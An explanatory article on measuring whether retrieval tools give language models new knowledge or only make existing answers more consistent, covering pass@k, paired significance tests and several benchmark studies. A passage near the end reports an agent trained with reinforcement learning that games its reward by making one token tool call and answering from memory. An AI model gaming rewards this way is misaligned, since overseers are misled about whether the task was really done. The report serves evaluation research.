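# How to tell whether retrieval gives a language model new knowledge or steadies what it already says

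## What is the difference between supplying knowledge and stabilising it?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one. Developers set the model's numerical parameters, called weights, by training it on a very large body of text. After training, the model can answer many factual questions from its weights alone, and what it can produce this way is called its parametric knowledge. Many systems add a retrieval tool, such as a search engine, a database lookup or a document index. The tool's output goes into the model's context, which is the text the model processes before it answers.

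Models often answer more questions correctly with retrieval than without it, but the accuracy score alone doesn't show why. Retrieval may have supplied facts that the model could not have produced, or it may have made the model more consistent in giving answers that it already gave some of the time.

### Answers as probabilities

A language model can give different answers to the same question on different attempts, because the software usually draws each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns. The probability of a correct answer therefore describes the model's performance on a question better than the result of a single attempt, which is one random draw.

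Turning off a model's randomness does not fully stop its answers from varying. The temperature setting controls how freely the model departs from the most probable token, and at temperature 0 the answer should in principle never change. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026), which compared three ways of connecting a model to company data, asked each of the three systems the same 20 questions three times at temperature 0. In 9 of the 60 question-system pairs, the three answers did not all receive the same grade.

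To measure what a retrieval tool adds, researchers need a baseline, often called the closed-book condition, in which the same model answers the same questions without the tool. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a test of little-known facts, gives the model only the question and uses the result as a probe of parametric knowledge. The condition with the tool varies more from study to study. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), models had to forecast benchmark scores from a written description. They could search the research literature up to four times, and each query returned at most two documents. The tool only supplies text, which the model still has to use, and retrieval improved the forecasts of GPT-5 but not those of Qwen3-32B.

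### Two questions that both reach 90%

Suppose we ask a model two questions. The first asks for the accession number, a unique code, that a protein database assigned to a sequence last week. The second asks what year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington, which was 2018. Suppose also that without a search tool, the model never gives the right accession number but answers 2018 in 40% of its attempts. With the tool, it answers each question correctly 90% of the time.

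The gain on the accession number is supply, because the model could not produce the number without the tool. The gain on the Pennington question is stabilisation, because the model already gave that answer some of the time and now gives it more often. Averaged over the two questions, accuracy rises from 20% to 90%. Supply accounts for 45 of those 70 points and stabilisation for 25, but a reader could not work out that split from the two averages alone.

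Whether retrieval supplies knowledge or stabilises it, the search tool may well have returned a page containing the answer. The two gains differ in what the model would have done without the page, so reading the page cannot show which occurred. Early work on retrieval did not make this distinction. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021) compared text from a model with and without retrieval, and concluded that retrieval "makes the model more knowledgeable". That may have been true, but the samples would look much the same if retrieval had only steadied what the model already said.

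There are nearly pure cases of each kind. *NovelAPIBench* (2026) tests whether a model can write code with unfamiliar software interfaces. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 0.7% of 1,670 tasks on its first attempt without outside knowledge, and 51.0% with the fullest set of retrieved material. When the search returned nothing about the interface a task required, success never exceeded 1.9%. This is a very clear case of supply, because the gain starts from almost nothing and disappears when the right document is missing.

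The clearest demonstration of stabilisation involves no tool. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve factual recall with reinforcement learning, which here means further training that rewards a model for each correct answer. They removed every test question that depended on a fact used in training, so the training could not have taught the model the tested facts. Llama-3.1-8B still improved from 30% to 46% on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions. Before the training, models often needed 16 or 32 attempts at a question to match what they later achieved in one or two. Given 256 attempts, the original models could usually reach the same facts, so the training had made correct answers that were previously rare more likely to appear in the first few attempts.

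The experiment also shows that stabilisation covers a wide range of cases. Yang and colleagues drew 128 answers to each question before the training and counted the correct ones. Among questions the model had failed when it took the most probable tokens, the training repaired about 84% of those with at least 65 correct samples, about 52% of those with 9 to 16, and 6 to 13% of those with none. Someone who asks once can hardly distinguish an answer with a 1% chance from one the model lacks. Under the definitions used here, however, making the first answer reliable counts as stabilising knowledge and adding the second counts as supplying it, because only the first is already in the model's output distribution.

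### Recognising an answer without producing it

A mixed case lies between the accession number and the Pennington question. A model may be unable to generate an answer unprompted, yet able to recognise it among candidates. For example, a search might return a page with five names, including the right one, which the model would never have come up with. The model can then reject the other four using knowledge stored in its weights. This gain counts as supply, since the model could not have given the answer alone, but the same page would be much less useful to a model with no trace of the fact.

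Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, showed how models get into this state. They trained open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. Every model family became able to verify a fact before it could generate it. For part of the training, verification could be well above chance while generation was close to zero. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated material, generation collapsed, while verification degraded more slowly.

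Davidson and colleagues also found the gap in a commercial model. Asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right one about half the time. When shown a score, it accepted correct ones 80% of the time and rejected incorrect ones 88% of the time. They consider a dispute between two people, one of whom has the score right. If the two judgements are independent, the model accepts the correct score and rejects the wrong one in 0.80 × 0.88, or 70%, of cases. A tool that only showed the model both scores could therefore improve on its unaided accuracy. However, the model would also accept both scores in about 10% of cases and neither in about 18%, which would leave the dispute unsettled.

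The gap between what a model knows and what it says can be extreme. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) pairs each correct answer to a question with each plausible incorrect one, and defines the model's knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The score can be the probability that the model would generate the answer, the probability that it would call the answer true when asked, or the output of a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01, and it never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 samples. When asked whether "Volvo Buses" was correct, it assigned a probability of 0.98 to yes, but it did the same for "BMW Group".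 The probe ranked all the correct answers above all the incorrect ones.

Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe ranked the true answer first in 9% of questions even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. But a probe reads activations that the model may not be able to use in its own answer, as the tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" shows. For retrieval, how well the model judges a candidate answer in its context is more relevant, and the hidden knowledge is smaller by that measure.

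A tool may not need to show the model the whole answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models only the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers of two or more tokens, depending on the model. Sok and colleagues acknowledge that some of this must be guesswork, since anyone told that an Olympic host city begins with "P" might try Paris. They therefore compared the correct opening with an incorrect one that suited the same type of answer and was about as probable in advance. Four models continued the correct opening with more confidence in 60 to 67% of questions, where chance would give 50%. But without the reference answer to guide the search, the models rarely found the correct opening, because they tended to prefer their own wrong one. Sok and colleagues suggest that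 retrieval could supply it.

Text can help a model answer a question even when it contains no part of the answer. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studied models that can write intermediate text, called thinking or reasoning, before they answer. The researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Related facts helped more than filler did. The model could not name the tenth king of Nepal directly, but it succeeded when its context held facts about the earlier kings, even though the researchers had removed any statement of the answer. These facts came from the model's own thinking rather than a search, so the experiment does not measure the effect of a search tool. It does show that added context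 can act as a cue, and a retrieved page about Nepalese history might work the same way.

### What it means for a model to lack a fact

Retrieval supplies knowledge only if the model lacked the fact, which can happen in several ways. The fact may never have appeared in the training text. It may have appeared but been stored too lossily to recall, which *The Cost of Compression* (2026) distinguishes from a fact that the model's memory does not cover. Later training can also block access to a fact that the model could once recall. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), fine-tuning a model on a specialist domain cut its exact-match score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 65.0 to 44.0, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly. This fits the pattern of models still recognising facts they can no longer recall, but the evidence is only suggestive because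 the multiple-choice tests cover different facts from TriviaQA.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to separate these meanings. An empty shelf is a fact the model never stored, and a lost key is a stored fact it cannot reach. The paper tests 13 models on WikiProfile, a new benchmark built from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia, with more than four million graded answers in total.

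Each fact links two things, for instance the Scottish band Love and Money and its founding bassist, Bobby Paterson. The test for encoding recreates the context in which the fact probably appeared in training. The model receives the Wikipedia text up to the point where the bassist's name should appear, typically about 100 words, and must complete the sentence. In a second version, it receives the same text followed by a direct question. Thinking is off in both versions so that the model cannot reason its way to an answer it has not stored.

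The test for knowing removes the lead-in. Two questions name the band and ask for the bassist, one in wording close to Wikipedia's and one in everyday language. Two more name the bassist and ask for the band. This reversal matters because models that can recall a fact in one direction often fail to recall it in the other, a weakness known as the reversal curse.

The model answers every question eight times at temperature 1. Its grade on a question q is the share of correct answers among those that a grading model could mark as right or wrong:

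g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

A model encodes a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding tasks. It knows the fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for all four questions. The test for encoding is less strict because reproducing a fact once in a helpful setting is evidence that the weights contain it, whereas a model that knows a fact should still produce it when the question's wording or direction changes.

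Calderon and colleagues measure whether a model knows each fact with thinking off and again with thinking on, then sort the facts into five knowledge profiles. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for two leading models of the time and a smaller open one.

| Profile | Meaning | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Encoded, known without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
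| Recall with thinking | Encoded, known only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | Encoded, not known even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
| Encoding failure | Neither encoded nor known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |
| Inference without encoding | Not encoded, known with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Frontier models encode 95 to 98% of the facts but fail to recall 25 to 33% of them without thinking (the paper elsewhere gives a range of 26 to 34%). Most of what would look like ignorance in an accuracy score is therefore a failure to recall encoded facts. These failures are more common for obscure facts. Gemini-3-Pro encodes 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it encodes, it directly recalls 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the obscure ones.

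On reversed questions too, models recognise answers better than they recall them. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were no harder than the original ones for any of the 13 models, and they were easier for nine.

In models trained to think, thinking recovers 40 to 65% of the facts that a model encodes but does not directly know, and less than 20% of the facts it does not encode. The recovery is partly stabilisation in the sense used here, because with thinking on, these models also answered the same question correctly in a larger share of attempts. The Gemma3 models, which had no such training and were only told to reason step by step, became more likely to give the right answer at least once but less likely to give it reliably.

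These categories do not correspond directly to supply and stabilisation. With eight gradable answers, a grade above 0.5 takes at least five correct ones, so a question that the model answers correctly 40% of the time will usually fail the test. One failed question out of four is enough to class the whole fact as not known. The Pennington question, at 40%, can therefore end up in the same profile as a question that the model never answers correctly. "Not known" in WikiProfile means not reliably known, and only the individual samples show whether the model ever produces the answer. "Encoded" is a generous standard, because a hundred words of the original article make a strong cue, and a fact that the model produces only after such a cue may never appear when it is given the question alone.

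The result is also limited because all the facts come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training data. Calderon and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to other material. A model is unlikely to encode 95% of the facts in a hospital's records or in last week's news. The study therefore makes stabilisation a serious possibility when a search tool that mostly returns encyclopaedic facts improves a model's answers, but it gives little reason to doubt that a tool searching private or recent documents supplies new knowledge.

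### Why the distinction matters

If a gain comes from stabilisation, another method might achieve it with fewer resources than a retrieval tool. One option is to turn on the model's thinking mode, though this takes extra computation for every answer. Another is reinforcement learning of the kind Yang and colleagues used, which takes extra computation only once, during training.

Asking many times and taking the most common answer helps only when the model gives the correct answer more often than any other. Suppose that the model correctly answers the Pennington question with 2018 in 40% of attempts and scatters its errors over a dozen other years. A vote over 32 attempts will then almost always return 2018. If it instead gives 2019 half the time, the vote will usually return 2019 and be wrong more often than a single attempt. Dominant wrong answers like this seem to be common on real questions,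 since Yang and colleagues found that voting over 32 answers brought only marginal gains. A retrieved page can overturn a dominant wrong answer, which a vote cannot do, so a stabilising tool may still be worth using.

Withholding a tool to stop a model from answering certain questions works only if the tool supplied the ability to answer them. The coding model in *NovelAPIBench* fails more than 99% of the time without its documentation. But if a model gives the right answer in 40% of attempts without a search engine, someone who asks it five times still has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of seeing that answer at least once.

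## Why does a higher score with retrieval not show that the model learned something new?

AI developers often report a model's score "with tools", meaning that the model could search the web, run code or do both during the test. For example, *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of tests by the developer Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 64.7% with tools on the exam of that name, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Its baseline, the score without tools, was 56.8%. The baseline has to come from the same model. Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 59.0% without tools, but subtracting this from 64.7% would mix the effect of the tools with the effects of every difference between the two models.

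Mythos Preview's gain of 7.9 points is a net gain of about 198 questions. The model might have gained 198 correct answers and lost none, or gained 500 and lost 302. In either case, we would not know whether it could have produced the additional correct answers without the tools.

Some of the gain may not come from retrieval. In the tool condition, Mythos Preview could search and fetch web pages, but it could also write and run code and use up to 3 million tokens. The comparison for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, was better matched because Anthropic capped both conditions at 1 million tokens. Anthropic also blocked web pages known to discuss the exam, and marked an answer wrong if the model appeared to have taken it from such a page. Without these precautions, the model could have copied answers from those pages.

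Both scores should also come from the same tester. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5 at 53% on the exam, with the model refusing 9% of the questions. The score in Anthropic's own table is 59.0%, and that 6-point difference is nearly as large as Mythos Preview's whole gain from tools.

### Kept, gained and lost answers

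Researchers can learn more by comparing the two results question by question. After one run without the tool and one with it, each question falls into one of four groups. The model kept a correct answer, gained one, lost one, or was wrong both times. The change in accuracy is the number gained minus the number lost, divided by the number of questions. Retention is the share of the originally correct answers that the model kept:

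retention = kept / (kept + lost)

A model can gain a question with a tool even if it could already answer it correctly some of the time. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly without a tool and an 80% chance with it. Running each condition once will give, on average, 100 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 questions gained and 100 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 8 lost. All 48 gains are stabilisation, because the model could already produce every answer without the tool. The eight losses don't mean the tool made the model worse at those questions, since it made a correct answer more likely on every question.

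Suppose instead that the model always answers 40 of the questions correctly without the tool and never answers the other 60 correctly. With the tool, it answers each question correctly 80% of the time. The expected counts are the same as before, as the table shows, but now the 48 gains come from knowledge the tool supplied, and the eight losses are errors the tool caused on questions the model already got right.

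| Situation | Chance correct without tool | Chance correct with tool | Kept | Gained | Lost | Wrong twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilisation | 0.4 on all 100 | 0.8 on all 100 | 32 | 48 | 8 | 12 |
| Supply by an unreliable tool | 1 on 40, 0 on 60 | 0.8 on all 100 | 32 | 48 | 8 | 12 |
| No effect | 0.5 on all 100 | 0.5 on all 100 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Sampling the baseline repeatedly would distinguish supply from stabilisation here. On a second run without the tool, the model would correctly answer about 19 of the 48 gained questions if the gains were stabilisation, and none if they were supply.

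In the last row, the tool does nothing. A researcher could still accurately list about 25 questions that the model failed without the tool and answered correctly with it. The overall scores would probably differ too. With one run in each condition, the standard deviation of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so a 7-point gain from a useless tool would not be unusual.

Real models vary in this way even when the test stays the same. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports results on Toolathlon, a set of 108 office and web tasks that each model attempted three times with the same tools. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded at least once on 88.0% of the tasks but all three times on only 71.3%, so it passed 18 tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. Comparing any two of the three runs would show, on average, six tasks gained and six lost.

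The variation also appears on easy problems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and close variants of a question.

Selecting questions by their result in a single run can make a tool appear to help when it has no effect. In the no-effect example, the model fails about 50 of the 100 questions without the tool. If a researcher retests only those 50 with the tool, the model will answer about 25 correctly, and accuracy will appear to rise from 0% to 50%. This gain comes only from the second attempt, since the model would also answer about 25 correctly if retested without the tool.

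This matters for benchmarks that remove questions a model can answer unaided. In *TIDE-Bench*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that without tools, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, scored 0.44 out of 1 on HotpotQA and 0.65 on SQuAD, two standard question sets for testing retrieval. To make the benchmark more sensitive to what tools contribute, they kept only the 500 questions from each set on which Qwen3-4B did worst, and its score on these was 0. The filtering is sensible, but the model may have missed some of these questions by chance. A fair test of a tool on them therefore needs a new run without the tool, because the run used to select them will understate what the model can do.

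### Gains and losses with a chemistry simulator

Zhang, Qomi and colleagues (2026), in *PHREEQC-MCQ-200*, counted kept, gained and lost answers for PHREEQC, a scientific program that simulates the chemistry of water, such as whether a mineral will dissolve in it. PHREEQC computes values rather than retrieving text, but the same comparison applies. Supply here would mean giving the model a number that it could not work out itself.

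The benchmark has 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, based on 21 scenarios that water chemistry experts wrote and reviewed. In the tool condition, the model must write an input file, run the simulator, find the relevant value in the output and choose a letter, all within 24 steps. In the baseline, it only chooses a letter. The table below shows the results for five models. The final column, which is not from the paper, gives the number of losses expected if a model's success without the simulator were unrelated to its success with it.

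| Model | Correct without simulator | Correct with simulator | Kept | Gained | Lost | Retention | Losses expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 84.0% | 64 | 104 | 10 | 86.5% | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.0% | 83.5% | 70 | 97 | 14 | 83.3% | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0% | 72.5% | 35 | 110 | 19 | 64.8% | 15 |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0% | 54.0% | 46 | 62 | 32 | 59.0% | 36 |
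| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 54.0% | 31 | 77 | 24 | 56.4% | 25 |

A model with a simulator also writes more text before it answers, and that alone might have improved its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a control in which the models reasoned step by step without the simulator (chain-of-thought prompting). Three of the five models improved by 6 to 8 points, and the other two got worse by 4. Longer reasoning did not replace the simulator. Sonnet wrote 140 times as much text as in the baseline, but its accuracy rose only from 37% to 43%, compared with 84% with the simulator.

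Given that result, and because the questions ask for precise computed values, the simulator probably supplied most of what the models lacked. The multiple-choice format makes this harder to confirm, because a model that guesses at random picks the correct letter in a quarter of its attempts. Over many attempts, it will almost always pick that letter at least once, even if it cannot produce the correct value.

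A model can also lose correct answers without losing knowledge, if those answers were lucky guesses. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding a tool is "never purely additive", since every model missed some questions with the simulator that it had answered correctly without it. But many of the correct baseline answers were probably lucky. The baseline scores, from 27% to 42%, are close to the 31.5% a model would get by always answering A, and Sonnet chose C for 101 of the 200 questions, although C was correct for only 48.

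The final column of the table supports this explanation. Sonnet answered 74 questions correctly without the simulator and failed 16% of all questions with it. If the two results were unrelated, it would fail about 12 of those 74 with the simulator, and it failed 10. For all five models, the actual number is within about four of the expected one. Retention on this benchmark therefore mostly reflects how accurate each model is with the simulator, and is little evidence that the simulator disrupted things the model knew.

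A tool can still lower a model's score. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a sixth model, scored 38.5% without the simulator and 23.5% with it, because it often ran out of steps and left 150 of the 200 questions unanswered. Such a loss comes from operating the tool, regardless of what information the tool provides.

### Why the same tool helps some models and not others

How much retrieval helps depends on the model as well as the tool. Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications*, tested this with 250 questions about inertial confinement fusion, in which lasers or other drivers compress a capsule of fuel until its atoms fuse. Each model attempted each question three times. Three language models graded the answers against a scoring guide, and one of them, GPT-5.4, was also being tested. The results are average marks out of 100, not percentages of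 correct answers.

Radha and colleagues compared answers from the model alone with answers based on literature retrieved by two systems, URSA and Open Deep Research. Gemma 4, the smaller of the two models they tested this way, improved from 34.7 to 48.5 with URSA and to 49.4 with Open Deep Research. GPT-5.4 scored 63.2 alone, 63.9 with URSA and 64.5 with Open Deep Research, and neither change was statistically significant. They conclude that retrieval helps when it fills a gap in the model's knowledge.

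The scores don't establish that explanation for Gemma's gain, though it is reasonable. Gemma improved because it made fewer critical errors in physics, and the scoring rules cap an answer with a critical error at 40 marks. A retrieved article might have supplied an equation that Gemma had not learned. It might equally have led Gemma to use the right equation more often, when it already did so in some attempts without retrieval. Either way, fewer answers would be capped and the average would rise. Checking whether Gemma ever avoided the same error without retrieval would help distinguish the two explanations.

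Retrieval can also help a stronger model more than a weaker one. It improved GPT-5's forecasts of benchmark scores but not those of the smaller Qwen3-32B. The effect of other tools also depends on the model. Anthropic tested two models on GDP.pdf, a set of tasks based on long professional documents, with and without tools for running code and cropping images. The tools raised Claude Fable 5's score from 82.7% to 87.1%, but the newer Fable 5.1 went from 85.4% to 85.1%. On a test of reading specialised charts, the same kinds of tools raised Fable 5.1's score from 42.6% to 86.2%. A claim that a tool adds a certain number of points is therefore incomplete unless it names the model and the test.

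A small gain has two main explanations. The model may have needed no new information, or it may have failed to find or use the information it needed. GPT-5.4's results on the fusion questions fit either explanation. It started 28.5 points ahead of Gemma, so it may already have known most of what the literature could offer. But it was still missing more than a third of the available marks, and the retrieval systems could evidently find useful material, since they helped Gemma on the same questions. No article could probably have provided some of the missing marks, because GPT-5.4 scored lowest on numerical calculation, where it averaged 55.3. Others may have depended on documents that the search missed or the model misread.

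Models do sometimes fail to use information available to them. When experts reviewed the errors on the PHREEQC questions, they found that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 often failed to use a correct value in the simulator's output. How a tool presents its output can also matter. GPT-5.1 scored 54.0% when the simulator returned an outline and the model had to open the relevant sections itself, but 63.5% when the output went straight into its context, shortened if it was very long.

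A researcher can investigate a small gain by giving the model a document that definitely contains the answer. If the model already answered correctly without the document, it didn't need it. If the model failed before and now succeeds, the search probably missed the information it needed. If it still fails, it either can't use the document or lacks another skill the question requires. Counting gained and lost answers also helps when the average barely changes, because a tool that corrects 30 answers and makes 30 others wrong leaves the average unchanged.

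### Testing whether a gain is larger than chance

Before asking where a gain came from, researchers need to establish that there was one. The usual method for right-or-wrong answers is McNemar's test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar. It is a paired test, which means that it compares the two results for each question, and it uses only the questions whose result changed. If the tool has no effect, each of these is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. The test measures how far the counts depart from an even split:

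χ² = (gained − lost)² / (gained + lost)

A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the tool had no effect. With 25 gained and 25 lost, the value is 0. For Sonnet on the PHREEQC questions, it is (104 − 10)² / 114, or about 78, so chance is not a plausible explanation. For GPT-5.1, it is (62 − 32)² / 94, or about 9.6. When few questions change, it's better to calculate the coin-toss probability directly.

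The test cannot show whether the tool supplied missing answers or made existing ones more reliable. In the examples with 48 gained and 8 lost, the value is 28.6 in either case. A significant result means only that the model was more accurate with the tool.

McNemar's test also compares one run from each condition, so another run might lead to a different conclusion. Zhang and colleagues repeated the simulator condition three times for each of the five models. Sonnet's score stayed within half a point of its original 84.0%. GPT-5.1 originally scored 54.0%, and its repeat runs scored 49.0%, 55.5% and 48.0%. At 48.0%, its lead over the baseline would be 18 questions instead of 30. If the results on 94 questions again differed between the conditions, χ² would be about 3.4, and the gain would no longer be significant.

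The remedy is to run both conditions several times. For each question, researchers can then subtract the share of correct answers without the tool from the share with it, and average the differences across questions. In the no-effect example, ten runs in each condition reduce the standard deviation of the measured gain from about 7 points to 2.2. Ten runs with the tool and only one without it would reduce it only to 5.2, because luck in the single baseline run would still affect every comparison.

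Repeating the same questions does not make up for having too few of them, because a different set might have produced a larger or smaller gain from the tool. Radha and colleagues estimated this uncertainty by bootstrapping. They averaged the three attempts at each question, then drew 10,000 new samples from these 250 averages, allowing the same question to appear more than once. The spread of the sample averages shows how much the result depends on the choice of questions. For Gemma, the two retrieval systems differed by 0.94 points, with a 95% interval from −3.70 to 5.80. If the comparison for GPT-5.4 is about as uncertain, its gain of 1.3 points with Open Deep Research is consistent with both no effect and a real improvement of several points.

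These methods assume the questions are independent, but often they aren't. The 200 PHREEQC questions come from 21 scenarios, and a model that misunderstands one scenario may fail several questions about it. Drawing whole scenarios in the bootstrap, instead of single questions, gives a more accurate interval. Repeated attempts at the same question aren't independent either, so a researcher who counts three attempts at 200 questions as 600 separate questions will overstate how certain the gain is.

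## How can repeated sampling show what the model could already produce?

A single attempt often misses an answer that a model gives only occasionally, so researchers turn off retrieval and ask each question many times. They usually report the results as pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

### Estimating pass@k

The obvious way to measure pass@4 is to draw four answers to each question and check whether any is correct, but the result depends heavily on luck. It's better to draw a larger number of answers, n, and count the correct ones, c. We can then work out how often a random choice of k answers from those n would contain no correct answer. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k answers from n, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only incorrect answers, so:

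pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 2 of 16 attempts. Of the 1820 ways to choose 4 of those attempts, 1001 include no correct answer, so the estimate of pass@4 is 1 − 1001/1820, or 45%. If fewer than k answers are incorrect, every choice of k includes a correct one and the estimate is 100%. The formula comes from HumanEval, a set of programming problems, according to *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025). A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, where c is the number of correct answers in n attempts, gives 41% here and is too low on average.

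When k equals n, the estimate depends only on whether any answer was correct, so it is as noisy as the obvious method. For this reason, *QuestA* (2025), which presents a method for training reasoning models, uses at least 2k answers to each question.

The formula applies to one question at a time, and the score for the whole test is the average over questions, as in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026). Pooling the answers first would give the wrong result. If a model always answers one question correctly and another incorrectly, half of the pooled answers are correct, and the formula would give a pass@4 of 94% instead of the correct 50%.

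The sampling settings also matter, because at a temperature near 0, 16 attempts would mostly produce the same answer. *WRAP++* (2026) drew 128 answers per question at a temperature of 0.6 to measure how much factual knowledge a model could recover. A comparison of a model with and without a tool should use the same settings for both.

### Comparing the curves with and without a tool

Pass@k can distinguish the two situations that each produced 48 gained and 8 lost answers. In the first, the model without the tool had a 40% chance of answering each question correctly. In the second, it always answered 40 of the 100 questions correctly and never the other 60. With the tool, its chance was 80% on every question in both situations. Without the tool, pass@k would rise toward 100% as k grows in the first situation but stay at 40% in the second.

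| Attempts (k) | Stabilisation: without tool | With tool | Gap | Supply: without tool | With tool | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 80.0% | 40.0 | 40.0% | 80.0% | 40.0 |
| 4 | 87.0% | 99.8% | 12.8 | 40.0% | 99.8% | 59.8 |
| 16 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 | 40.0% | 100.0% | 60.0 |

If the tool only makes the model give answers it could already produce more often, the success rate without the tool approaches the rate with it as the number of attempts, k, grows. The gap persists if the tool supplies answers the model can't produce alone, because more attempts without the tool don't help. Here the gap even widens, because the tool sometimes fails and repeated attempts make up for those failures.

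This reading comes from a debate about reinforcement learning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up when both had many attempts. They concluded that the training had made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. Researchers who dispute this conclusion still interpret the curves in the same way, as in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). Reporting the whole curve helps because pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions, as *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out.

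Many tools probably do some of both, in which case the average curve shows a gap that shrinks without closing. Researchers can separate the two effects by sorting the questions the tool helped with by their baseline success rate. A question with 6 correct baseline answers out of 16 is a case of stabilisation, while one with none is a candidate for supply. Researchers need new baseline answers for this sorting, as they do whenever they select questions because the model failed them.

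*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) proposes Cover@τ, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. On the OMEGA maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 14.9% of the problems in at least 20% of its attempts, but only 1.1% in at least 80%. Retrieval that only stabilises answers would raise the share at a high threshold, such as 80%, and leave the share at a very low threshold about the same. Retrieval that reliably supplies new answers would raise both.

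Two models with the same pass@k can solve different questions, just as two models with the same accuracy can. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave two versions of a model 64 attempts at each of 100 maths problems. Both versions solved 84, but each solved three that the other did not. This difference could easily be due to chance, but researchers who compare a model with and without a tool should report how many problems were solved in both conditions as well as the total for each.

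### A test with a knowledge graph

*Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* (Sun and Kazakov, 2026) measured pass@16 with and without a tool for several trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The tool gave access to Freebase, a knowledge graph (a database of links between people, places and other things). The questions came from Complex WebQuestions, a standard test that often requires following several links.

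The model had four lookup commands. Two list the types of link that lead out of or into an entry, such as a person's place of birth, and two list the entries at the other end of a given link. The model could use these commands in up to five turns before answering. Sun and Kazakov deliberately kept the interface minimal. Entries have codes such as m.0d3k14, and a failed lookup returns an empty list with no explanation.

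They trained the versions with reinforcement learning and varied what the training rewarded. Their most accurate 7B version, self-distill, also learned from an earlier version's successful transcripts. They sampled 16 answers from self-distill for each of 200 questions, with and without the tool.

| Attempts (k) | With tool | Without tool | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.4% | 26.4% | 12.0 |
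| 4 | 44.2% | 32.0% | 12.2 |
| 8 | 46.3% | 34.3% | 12.0 |
| 16 | 48.0% | 36.5% | 11.5 |

The gap between the model's scores with and without the tool hardly changes with more attempts, which suggests that retrieval supplies new knowledge. At k = 16, the model solved 96 questions with the tool and 73 without it. Those 73 are fewer than it solved on an average single attempt with the tool. The gap fell from 12.0 to 11.5 points, a difference of one question, which is not evidence that extra attempts were closing it.

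Another version, R-stepwise, gave a very different result. Its reward gave marks for the right answer, but also for well-formed calls and for looking up a relevant type of link. The model learned to make exactly one call per question, always using the command that lists outgoing links, the only one that never returns an empty list. It then answered from memory. On 500 questions, with 16 attempts each at a higher temperature, its pass@16 was 0.4 points lower with the tool than without it, a difference of two questions. A count of its tool calls would not have revealed that the model wasn't using what they returned.

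### Answers that match the tool's output

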